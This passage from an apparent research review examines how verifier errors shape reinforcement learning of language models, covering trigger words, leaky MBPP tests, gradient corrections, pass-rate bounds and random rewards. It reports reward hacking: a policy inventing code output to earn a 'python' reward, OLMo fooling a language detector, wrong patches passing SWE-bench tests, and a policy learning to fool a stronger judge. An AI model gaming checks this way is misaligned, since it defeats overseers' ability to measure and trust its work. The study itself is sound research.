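The two trigger words had such different effects because the policy answered differently when it used each one. It earned the reward for "Certainly" by opening with that word, then did the arithmetic as usual. To earn the reward for "python", it wrote code that it couldn't run and made up the output, so the false reward favored responses with invented answers.

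Egashira and colleagues measure this association with a quantity they call the conditional advantage. They calculate each response's advantage from its true correctness, and then average over the set $S_t$ of responses that contain the trigger $t$:

$$C(t)=\frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{i\in S_t}A_i^*$$

A positive value means that responses with the trigger are correct more often than average. The team used 51 three-word phrases as triggers, with a separate training run for each. These four show the range of outcomes:

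| Trigger phrase | Share of responses before training | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

Phrases that appeared with correct arithmetic became more common during training and led to a plateau. "Let me verify" appeared with wrong answers and was rare enough that the policy stopped using it before the false reward could reinforce it. "Reason step by" was equally unhelpful but about twice as common, and the policy ended up repeating the prompt, which contains the phrase, instead of solving the problem.

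An audit before training would not reveal most of this. The phrases "Add the first" and "let me verify" were about equally common, yet one lowered the score by 17 points more than the other. In another test, the team halved the range of near misses the verifier accepted by keeping only those on one side of the true value. The initial false-positive rate fell, but final accuracy got worse, especially for OLMo, probably because the policy learned to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

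A high false-negative rate can be just as uninformative. One verifier rejected every correct answer written in English, so its false-negative rate started near 100%. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic. OLMo inserted repeated English words that made the language detector misclassify its answers. Both runs were delayed but didn't collapse.

Whether the policy finds the error also depends on the policy. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote "python" during training, so it didn't collapse as the other models had. Rewarding "python" only half the time had almost no effect on the original models. Similarly, Huang and colleagues' policy never learned to exploit the small model judge, despite the judge's obvious weaknesses.

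The rate $J$ describes such a verifier correctly at any one moment, but $J$ changes as the policy changes. A verifier with the "python" error can start with $J$ near 1, because few responses contain the word, and end with $J$ near 0.

Occasional access to a correct verifier helped in some cases. With one used every tenth step, training that would have plateaued was only delayed. Preventing the "python" collapse required a correct verifier every second step. Even then, the policy usually kept writing the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

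All of these errors were artificial, and the task was a single kind of arithmetic. The same patterns appeared with three random seeds, two other training algorithms and a 32-billion-parameter model, so they are unlikely to be specific to one setup. The experiments do not measure how often real verifiers contain a trigger that is both easy to find and harmful.

### Leaky tests in a real dataset

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied false positives that already exist in a common dataset. Zhang trained one set of models with MBPP's few original tests as the reward and another with only the far more numerous extra tests from MBPP+. The training differed only in the tests, whereas the SWE-Gym runs also differed in their tasks.

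The main experiment used Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, 250 training problems, groups of eight rollouts and 400 steps, with five seeds for each set of tests. Zhang fixed the main analysis in advance, including a maximum acceptable loss of 1.5 points. The final evaluation used 292 other problems from MBPP and HumanEval+, always graded by the extra tests.

Models trained with the original tests earned 8.37 points more reward during training than the others. On the held-out problems, they scored 0.20 points lower, with a 90% interval from 0.74 points lower to 0.42 higher. The extra reward therefore came from easier grading, which had no detectable effect on ability.

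That is less reassuring than it sounds, because training improved the models only slightly. Accuracy rose by 2.3 to 2.9 points on the held-out MBPP problems and by about 1.6 on HumanEval+, or roughly 2 points overall. A loss of 0.75 points, which the data can't quite rule out, would be more than a third of that gain, and the acceptable loss of 1.5 points would be about three quarters of it.

The extra tests weren't a perfect verifier either. Zhang examined all 2,821 responses in the main experiment that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. Only 47.57% contained wrong code, with an interval of 36.4% to 60.5% because the cases cluster in a few problems. Most of the others failed because of faults in the extra tests, such as an input that broke the problem's rules or a test that enforced an arbitrary convention. The experiment therefore compares a verifier with many false positives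 to one with fewer false positives and more false negatives. Final grading also used the extra tests, so any bias from this should have favored the models trained on them.

The policy showed no sign of learning to exploit the weak tests. False positives made up 14.5% of rewarded responses in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, and the untrained model was already writing the same kinds of wrong program. Among 55 wrong programs for the most affected problem, no two were identical, and a search for deliberate tricks found none.

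In 11.9% of the groups with at least one accepted rollout, every accepted program failed the extra tests, so all the positive advantages went to false positives. But a program that wrongly passes the tests for one MBPP problem is usually no use on another. In Egashira and colleagues' experiment, "Python" earned a reward on every problem, so the policy could learn one habit. Whether the same wrong answer is rewarded across problems probably matters more than the overall error rate.

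Two other small models, deepseek-coder-1.3b-instruct and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, gave similar results. Code that was actually wrong made up 45.37% and 62.78% of their false positives, respectively, and doubling the training to 800 steps produced no clear increase in false positives. The evidence for Llama is weaker because a modest increase could easily have gone undetected in its runs. On held-out problems whose original tests were known to accept some programs that fail the extra tests, training with the original tests appeared to lower the Qwen model's score by 1.6 points, but the deepseek model showed the opposite effect.

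None of this shows how a stronger model would behave, or what would happen over thousands of training steps. A stronger model could find a pattern that passes many weak tests, such as handling only the most common kind of input.

The most useful result may be a way to find weak tests before training that takes little compute. Zhang sampled 16 programs per problem and measured what share of those passing the original tests failed the extra ones. That share predicted where false positives would appear during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80. Flagged problems had a false-positive share of 45.9%, against 2.1% for the rest. Repairing the tests for the 18 worst problems would remove about half of the false positives.

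### Correcting the gradient

If the error rates are known, developers can try to compensate for them during training. Cai and colleagues (2025) proposed two ways to do this, which Gupta and Joshi call a backward and a forward correction.

The backward correction follows from the formula for the expected reward. Replacing each reward $r$ with

$$\hat r=\frac{r-\rho^+}{J}$$

gives a value that averages 1 for correct responses and 0 for wrong ones. With both error rates at 10%, an accepted response gets 1.125 and a rejected one −0.125. With a false-positive rate of 40% and a false-negative rate of 50%, $J$ is 0.1 and the values become 6 and −4. The average is still right, but single updates swing wildly.

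The forward correction needs only the false-negative rate, $\rho^-$. It gives each accepted response a weight of $\rho^-$ and each rejected one a weight of $-(1-\rho^-)$. The expected weight is then zero for a correct response and $-J$ for a wrong one, so the average update still moves away from wrong answers. The correction doesn't divide by $J$, and the weights stay small.

Cai and colleagues estimate the false-negative rate during training by sending about 10% of the rejected responses to a small model. Calculating the rate from the model's verdicts also requires the number of correct responses that the verifier accepted.

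The correction has to come after GRPO's normalization. Subtracting one constant from every reward in a group and dividing by another doesn't change the advantages, so a correction applied before normalization would cancel out. Egashira and colleagues describe Cai and colleagues' method as essentially changing the learning rate, which suits errors that mainly slow learning.

Gupta and Joshi report that, under artificial false negatives that depended on the answer's format, training reached 31.2 points with the forward correction and 20.4 without it. With real verifiers, the gains over a rule-based reward were only 1.2 to 2.8 points. El Mansouri and colleagues gained up to 6.7 points on math with a similar method after measuring the error rates on a labeled sample.

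The corrections fail on wrong reference answers. Zhu and Kang trained on a dataset in which half the references were wrong and gave the forward correction the true noise rate, but it did no better than plain GRPO. Four other algorithms with features that might have reduced the effect of noise also did no better than GRPO. All five scored 3.1 to 7.3 points lower than training on clean data. On the BIRD questions, the forward correction didn't help consistently, and it made GPT-OSS-120B significantly worse.

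The reason is that these methods apply one average rate to every problem. If half the references are wrong, the false-negative rate might average 50%, but it is 0% on problems with correct references and 100% on the rest. Both corrections also give every accepted response a higher value than every rejected one, so when a reference is wrong, a wrong answer that matches it still ranks above the correct answers, whatever rate the program uses.

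The two corrections also can't recover a missing gradient. If the verifier rejects all eight rollouts in a group, they all get the same corrected value, so the rewards don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Someone has to fix the reference or send the rejected answers to another checker. According to Gupta and Joshi, no one has tested either correction on false positives that a policy can learn to cause. A false-positive rate estimated at the start of such a run would soon be wrong, and even an up-to-date rate wouldn't change which responses earn the reward.

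## Estimating what a reward teaches from partial coverage

When the average reward rises during training, it is tempting to conclude that the model has learned the domain. That conclusion can fail in five ways:

- The dataset's builders excluded problems that the verifier couldn't score, and the model may not have improved on those.
- The verifier returned no verdict on some responses, and the training code gave them a reward anyway.
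- Some verdicts were wrong, perhaps more of them at the end of the run than at the start.
- The verifier checked the final answer or the tested behavior, but not the reasoning.
- The model would have improved even if the rewards had carried no information.

Statistical methods can correct for wrong verdicts and limit how far excluded problems and missing verdicts could throw off the estimate. Further experiments are needed to assess reasoning that the checker didn't examine and to identify gains that the reward didn't cause.

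### Correcting the pass rate

Medical screening tests raise the same problem. Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, showed that the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of the share who have a disease, and gave an adjustment. For a verifier that accepts a share $q$ of responses, the true share of correct responses is

$$p=\frac{q-\rho^+}{J}$$

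Suppose the verifier accepts 50% of responses, with a false-positive rate of 0.05 and a false-negative rate of 0.15. Then $J$ is 0.80 and the true rate is 0.45/0.80, or 0.5625.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies this formula to language models that grade responses. It shows that the raw rate is correct only when the true rate equals $\rho^+/(\rho^++\rho^-)$, which is 25% in the example. The raw rate is too high when the true rate is below that value and too low when it is above. If the error rates stay constant, the observed gain is $J$ times the true gain, so the raw scores understate an improvement.

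The error rates themselves are estimates, usually from responses that people have labeled. If people labeled $m_0$ wrong and $m_1$ correct responses, and the verifier scored $n$ others, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

$$\frac{1}{J^2}\left[\frac{q(1-q)}{n}+(1-p)^2\frac{\rho^+(1-\rho^+)}{m_0}+p^2\frac{\rho^-(1-\rho^-)}{m_1}\right]$$

With 1,000 scored responses and 100 labels of each kind, the 95% interval in the example runs from 50% to 63%, or about 6.7 points on either side. Scoring an unlimited number of further responses would narrow it only to 5.4 points on either side, so adding human labels would help more.

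The correction fails when there are too few labels or the judge is very inaccurate. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), one error rate was estimated from only three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge flagged no defects in a batch where human reviewers confirmed 23, and no adjustment to a count of zero can recover those defects.

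### Bounding what the verifier didn't score

The corrected rate describes only the responses that received a verdict. If people can put a share $c$ of a domain in scorable form, and the model gets $p$ of that part right, its accuracy over the whole domain lies between

$$cp \quad\text{and}\quad cp+(1-c)$$

because its accuracy on the rest could be anything from 0 to 1. With 60% of the domain scorable and a corrected rate of 0.5625, the limits are 0.34 and 0.74. If the verifier also returns no verdict on 5% of the responses to scorable problems, they widen to 0.32 and 0.75. Sampling more responses to the scorable problems doesn't bring the limits closer together.

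The economists Manski and Molinari used the same reasoning during the COVID-19 pandemic, when most people hadn't taken a test. In *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*, they bounded the infection rate by combining the available data with assumptions about test accuracy and infection among untested people. Their bounds rely on the share of people tested and the share of positive results, as NBER's *What Can We Learn about COVID-19 Infection Rates and Infection Fatality Rates* explains.

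If we assume that a reasoning model is no more accurate on the unscored problems than on the scored ones, the upper limit falls from 0.74 to 0.56. This assumption is plausible for proofs but doubtful for the yes/no questions that *Big-Math* also excluded, since a model can often guess those.

Improvements in accuracy are even harder to bound than accuracy itself. Suppose accuracy rises from 0.40 to 0.5625 on the 60% of problems that the checker can score. Without further assumptions, the change over the whole domain could range from a loss of about 30 points to a gain of about 50. If training did not lower accuracy on the unscored problems, the gain is at least about 10 points.

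But training a model on one subject can lower its scores in another. Cai and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B on math without correcting the verifier's errors. Gupta and Joshi report that the model's score on ARC-C, a set of science exam questions, fell from 73.9 to 43.9 after this training.

### Error rates from another model

A common shortcut is to measure a verifier's error rates once and reuse them for later models. This works only if the verifier is equally likely to reject a correct response from any model, and equally likely to accept a wrong one. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge without reference answers that rejected 68% of wrong responses from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one. In Zhang's exploratory test on Python problems, even the best judge was far worse at catching frontier models' errors than a weaker policy's.

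A verifier's average error rate can change even if it treats each problem the same way as before. The judge in Gupta and Joshi's example rejected 49.0% of correct responses in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% in the easiest. If 10% of a policy's correct responses come from the hardest group and the rest from the easiest, the average false-negative rate is 5.4%. If the policy improves until 40% come from the hardest group, the average rises to 20%.

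Correcting the pass rate with old error rates can make a false gain look larger. Suppose true accuracy stays at 56%, but the policy learns to write wrong answers that the verifier accepts, raising the false-positive rate from 5% to 25%. The observed pass rate then rises from 50% to 59%. Correcting with the old rates gives an estimated accuracy of 67%, a false gain of 11 points instead of the 9 seen in the uncorrected pass rate.

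*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that using shared error rates for two models can even reverse a comparison between them. In the study, Mistral Large judged biology answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and its $J$ was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's.

| Estimate of Gemma's lead | Points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True lead | +4.8 | |
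| Raw judge scores | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Corrected with shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Corrected with separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++ | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

PPI++ starts with a model's accuracy on a human-labeled sample of its responses, then adjusts for the difference between the judge's scores on that sample and on the full set. It was the only method to get the direction right, but it overstated the lead. Fiedler recommends reporting $J$ for each model and the difference between them, and making weaker claims when $J$ is low or the difference is large.

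Fiedler compared two unrelated models, but comparing a policy before and after training poses the same problem. The two sets of responses differ, often in the ways that the verifier rewarded.

### What random rewards can do

Even a perfectly measured gain doesn't show that the reward caused it. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on DeepScaleR problems with GRPO, varying only the reward between runs. The model started at 49.4% on MATH-500, and the table shows its gains in percentage points.

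| Reward | Responses that earn it | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | Those that match the reference | +29.1 | +15.3 |
| Incorrect labels | Those that match a wrong answer the model often gives | +24.1 | +10.2 |
| Random | Half of all responses, by chance | +21.4 | +10.2 |
| Format | Those with something in a box | +13.8 | +10.3 |

On AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than the model, the gains from rewards other than the one for correct answers ranged from −0.4 to +4.5 points. Correct answers among the supposedly incorrect labels may have raised the figures for the incorrect-label reward, as Zhu and Kang argue. That objection doesn't apply to the random rewards, which give both correct and wrong responses an average advantage of zero.

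Shao and colleagues attribute the random-reward gain to clipping, GRPO's limit on the gain from changing a token's probability in a single step. With the usual limit of 20%, a token's probability can rise from 50% to 60%, but only from 1% to 1.2%. Clipping may therefore strengthen whatever the model already tends to do.

About 65% of this model's answers contained Python code, though the model had no way to run it. Those answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Random rewards raised the share of answers with code to 95.6%. If the accuracy of each kind of answer had stayed the same, this shift alone would have added about 10 points, roughly half the gain. Making the model begin with a sentence about using Python added 15.0 points without any training.

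Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, reject the clipping explanation. In their runs with the same model, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and accuracy often improved when they switched it off. Shao and colleagues' runs without clipping had not reproduced the gain in 650 steps, although accuracy in further runs rose or fell by chance.

Chen and colleagues instead argue that strong models benefit because random rewards do them less damage. If $n$ of $G$ rollouts are correct, they calculate the expected loss of useful signal as

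$$\frac{n(G-n)}{G}$$

This falls as $n$ rises above half the group, but it is symmetric, so a group with 2 correct rollouts out of 16 loses as much as a group with 14. It also measures lost signal, which can't by itself explain an improvement. Their experiments are more persuasive than this theory. A Llama model trained on another model's reasoning rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 with random rewards and no clipping, before its training became unstable.

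In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attribute the gains to contamination, because Qwen had already seen the test problems. Given only the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B produced the right answer 53.6% of the time, compared with 2.4% for Llama3.1-8B. On LiveMathBench, a newer benchmark, Qwen was right only 2.0% of the time. When they trained Qwen on newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards brought steady gains.

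They also found that the standard chat format lowered the untrained model's score. Much of the apparent gain on MATH-500 only restored what the model could already do without that format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compare the starting scores in several reinforcement-learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardized results. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports that the model improved on the same LiveMathBench questions under correct, incorrect and random rewards, which may mean that it was learning the answer format.

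Contamination can't be the whole explanation, because Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, obtained gains from random rewards on synthetic math problems. They took two checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B, one from the end of pre-training and one from shortly afterward, when training had moved to more specialized data. They trained both on identical stored responses with identical random rewards, 16 times for each combination:

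| Model that wrote the responses | Average gain of the earlier checkpoint | Average gain of the later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | +0.6 points | +4.5 points |
| Later checkpoint | +2.9 points | +13.7 points |

The later checkpoint gained more from the same data, so the difference can't be due to the number of correct responses that happened to earn a reward. In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens. When the prompt still contained the instruction to solve a math problem, a checkpoint that started at 20.5% reached as much as 68.5%. Without the instruction, it stayed between 14.5% and 23%.

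They conclude that training can bring out abilities a model already has but doesn't reliably use. The highest figures need caution because they come from the best of many runs, chosen by test accuracy. Choosing a run this way uses information about correctness, even though the rewards carried none.

These explanations are partly compatible, since a better answer format, more use of code and memorized problems could all have contributed to the gains on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. A study of what correct rewards teach should therefore include training runs of the same model with random and format rewards. In Shao and colleagues' experiment, correct rewards added 7.7 points more than random ones on MATH-500 and 5.1 more on AIME 2024. Those differences are better estimates of the value of correct verdicts than the full gains, although the effects may not be additive.

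### Transfer beyond what the verifier scores

To test transfer directly, researchers could train a model on scorable problems and have people grade its responses to the excluded kinds, such as proofs. They would then compare these grades with those of the untrained model and a model trained on random rewards. Several experiments approximate parts of this design, and their results conflict.

Some studies test whether training on simple answers helps with complicated ones. On HardVerify-Math, Xu and colleagues' models scored 5.6 and 6.9 points lower after training on easily checked answers than after training on ordinary Big-Math problems. Aggarwal and colleagues, using a strong judge, found a difference of only 1.35 points between training on mostly simple answers and training on complicated ones.

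Evidence is also mixed on whether training on final answers improves reasoning. It made sound reasoning more common in Wen and colleagues' model, but in Ding and colleagues' run the share of correct answers with flawed reasoning stayed about the same.

Two further results in Gupta and Joshi's survey show no transfer. In a logic benchmark, the task was to find a rule that classifies examples, but the checker tested only the resulting labels. After training, one model answered up to 74% of the hard tasks by listing the labels instead of giving a rule.

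The other result comes from Mahmoud and colleagues, who used written grading criteria as the reward. Even when a strong judge applied the criteria, judges that didn't see the criteria preferred the untrained model's responses on 78.4% of prompts. The policy had improved on the listed criteria, but according to those judges its responses got worse overall.

Transfer seems more likely when the scored and unscored tasks require the same skill and the policy has no easier way to earn the reward. None of these experiments tests transfer from short answers to full proofs.

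### Ways to measure a verifier's coverage

| Method | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Constructed equivalents | Which answer forms a checker rejects | How often the policy writes each form |
| Stronger tests on sampled programs | Which problems have weak tests | Faults in the stronger tests, and tricks the policy learns later |
| Executed counterexamples | That a particular verdict is wrong | How common such errors are |
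| Human-labeled samples | Both error rates and the true pass rate | Rare errors |
| A second trusted score | When reward and quality diverge | Errors that both scorers make |

Testing a checker on constructed equivalents, as Xin's audit does, requires no labels and runs on ordinary processors. The results are more informative when combined with a count of how often the policy uses each form. If a checker rejects 37% of correct answers with stray punctuation, and 2% of the policy's correct answers have it, stray punctuation adds about 0.7 percentage points to the false-negative rate.

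Zhang found that running stronger tests on a few sampled programs per problem before training can show where false positives will occur. However, the stronger tests may not include the original ones. For 313 of the 378 MBPP problems, the original and extra tests share no inputs, so a program can pass the extra tests and fail the originals. New tests can also be wrong. Gupta and Joshi report that 61.9% of the repair tests that language models wrote in Rajan's audit were defective and rejected the reference fix.

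Finding a wrong answer that passes a checker shows that the checker has a gap, but failing to find one proves little. In the same audit, an automated attacker found a wrong patch that passed on 18.4% of sampled SWE-bench Verified tasks in a single attempt, and on 28.5% when it could keep trying. The search can also lead to inexpensive repairs, as when Rajan's system fixed 9 of 11 exploitable coding tasks for $3.60.

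Human labels are expensive, so it matters which responses people label. Labeling only accepted responses gives the verifier's precision, but not how many correct responses it rejected. Sampling from both groups gives the true pass rate directly:

$$p=q\,a+(1-q)\,b$$

Here $a$ is the share of accepted responses that are correct and $b$ is the share of rejected responses that are correct. In the example with a 50% pass rate, $a$ would be about 96% and $b$ about 17%, which again gives a true rate of 56%. With 1,000 scored responses and 100 labels from each group, the 95% interval is about 4.8 points on either side, compared with 6.7 points for the correction formula with the same number of labels. Labeling fresh samples at the start and end of training also avoids assuming that error rates stay constant.

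A second score can track the policy throughout a run, as GPT-4o's grades did for Huang and colleagues. The second scorer has to make different mistakes from the first, and adding more judges may not ensure this. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which the errors of nine frontier judges overlapped so much that together they were worth about two independent votes. In another study, a policy trained against a reasoning judge also learned to fool the stronger judge meant to provide the true score. Some human labels are therefore still necessary, even when two judges agree.

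### What to report

Gupta and Joshi propose a list of what papers on this kind of training should report:

| Subject | What to report |
|---|---|
| Verifier | Its name, version, extraction settings and coverage; whether it sees the whole response; its output limit; and, separately, the grader for the final evaluation |
| Verifier errors | Both error rates, or $J$ with an interval, on the policy's own responses at the start and end of training; whether errors are random or systematic; attempts to fool model judges; and the share of invalid responses |
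| Training | A trusted score beside the reward; the final and best checkpoints; success in one attempt and in several; and variation between runs |
| Evaluation | More than one model family; random and format rewards as baselines; benchmarks newer than the model; a test for contamination; and results by problem and category |
| Rewards without reference answers | The accuracy of the rewards, not only of the labels the model generates for itself |
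| Data and release | Audited reference answers; filtering of any model-written training solutions by their true quality; and published verdicts and code |

Extraction settings belong on the list because they can determine the result. The four checkers in Xin's audit accepted anywhere from none to all of the answers in scientific notation. Results by problem matter because averages can hide losses. In one study, models trained on their own majority answers lost the ability to solve 21.6% of problems and gained it for only 0.7%, while average accuracy stayed flat or rose.

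The accuracy of rewards and labels can also differ widely. In another study, which used majority answers as labels, only 37% of the labels were correct at the start of training, but 92% of the rewards were. When the majority answer was wrong, most wrong responses didn't match it, so they correctly received no reward.

The list doesn't explicitly include task coverage. To calculate bounds for the whole domain, a reader also needs to know how many problems the builders started with, how many they excluded for each reason, and how many never received a verdict.
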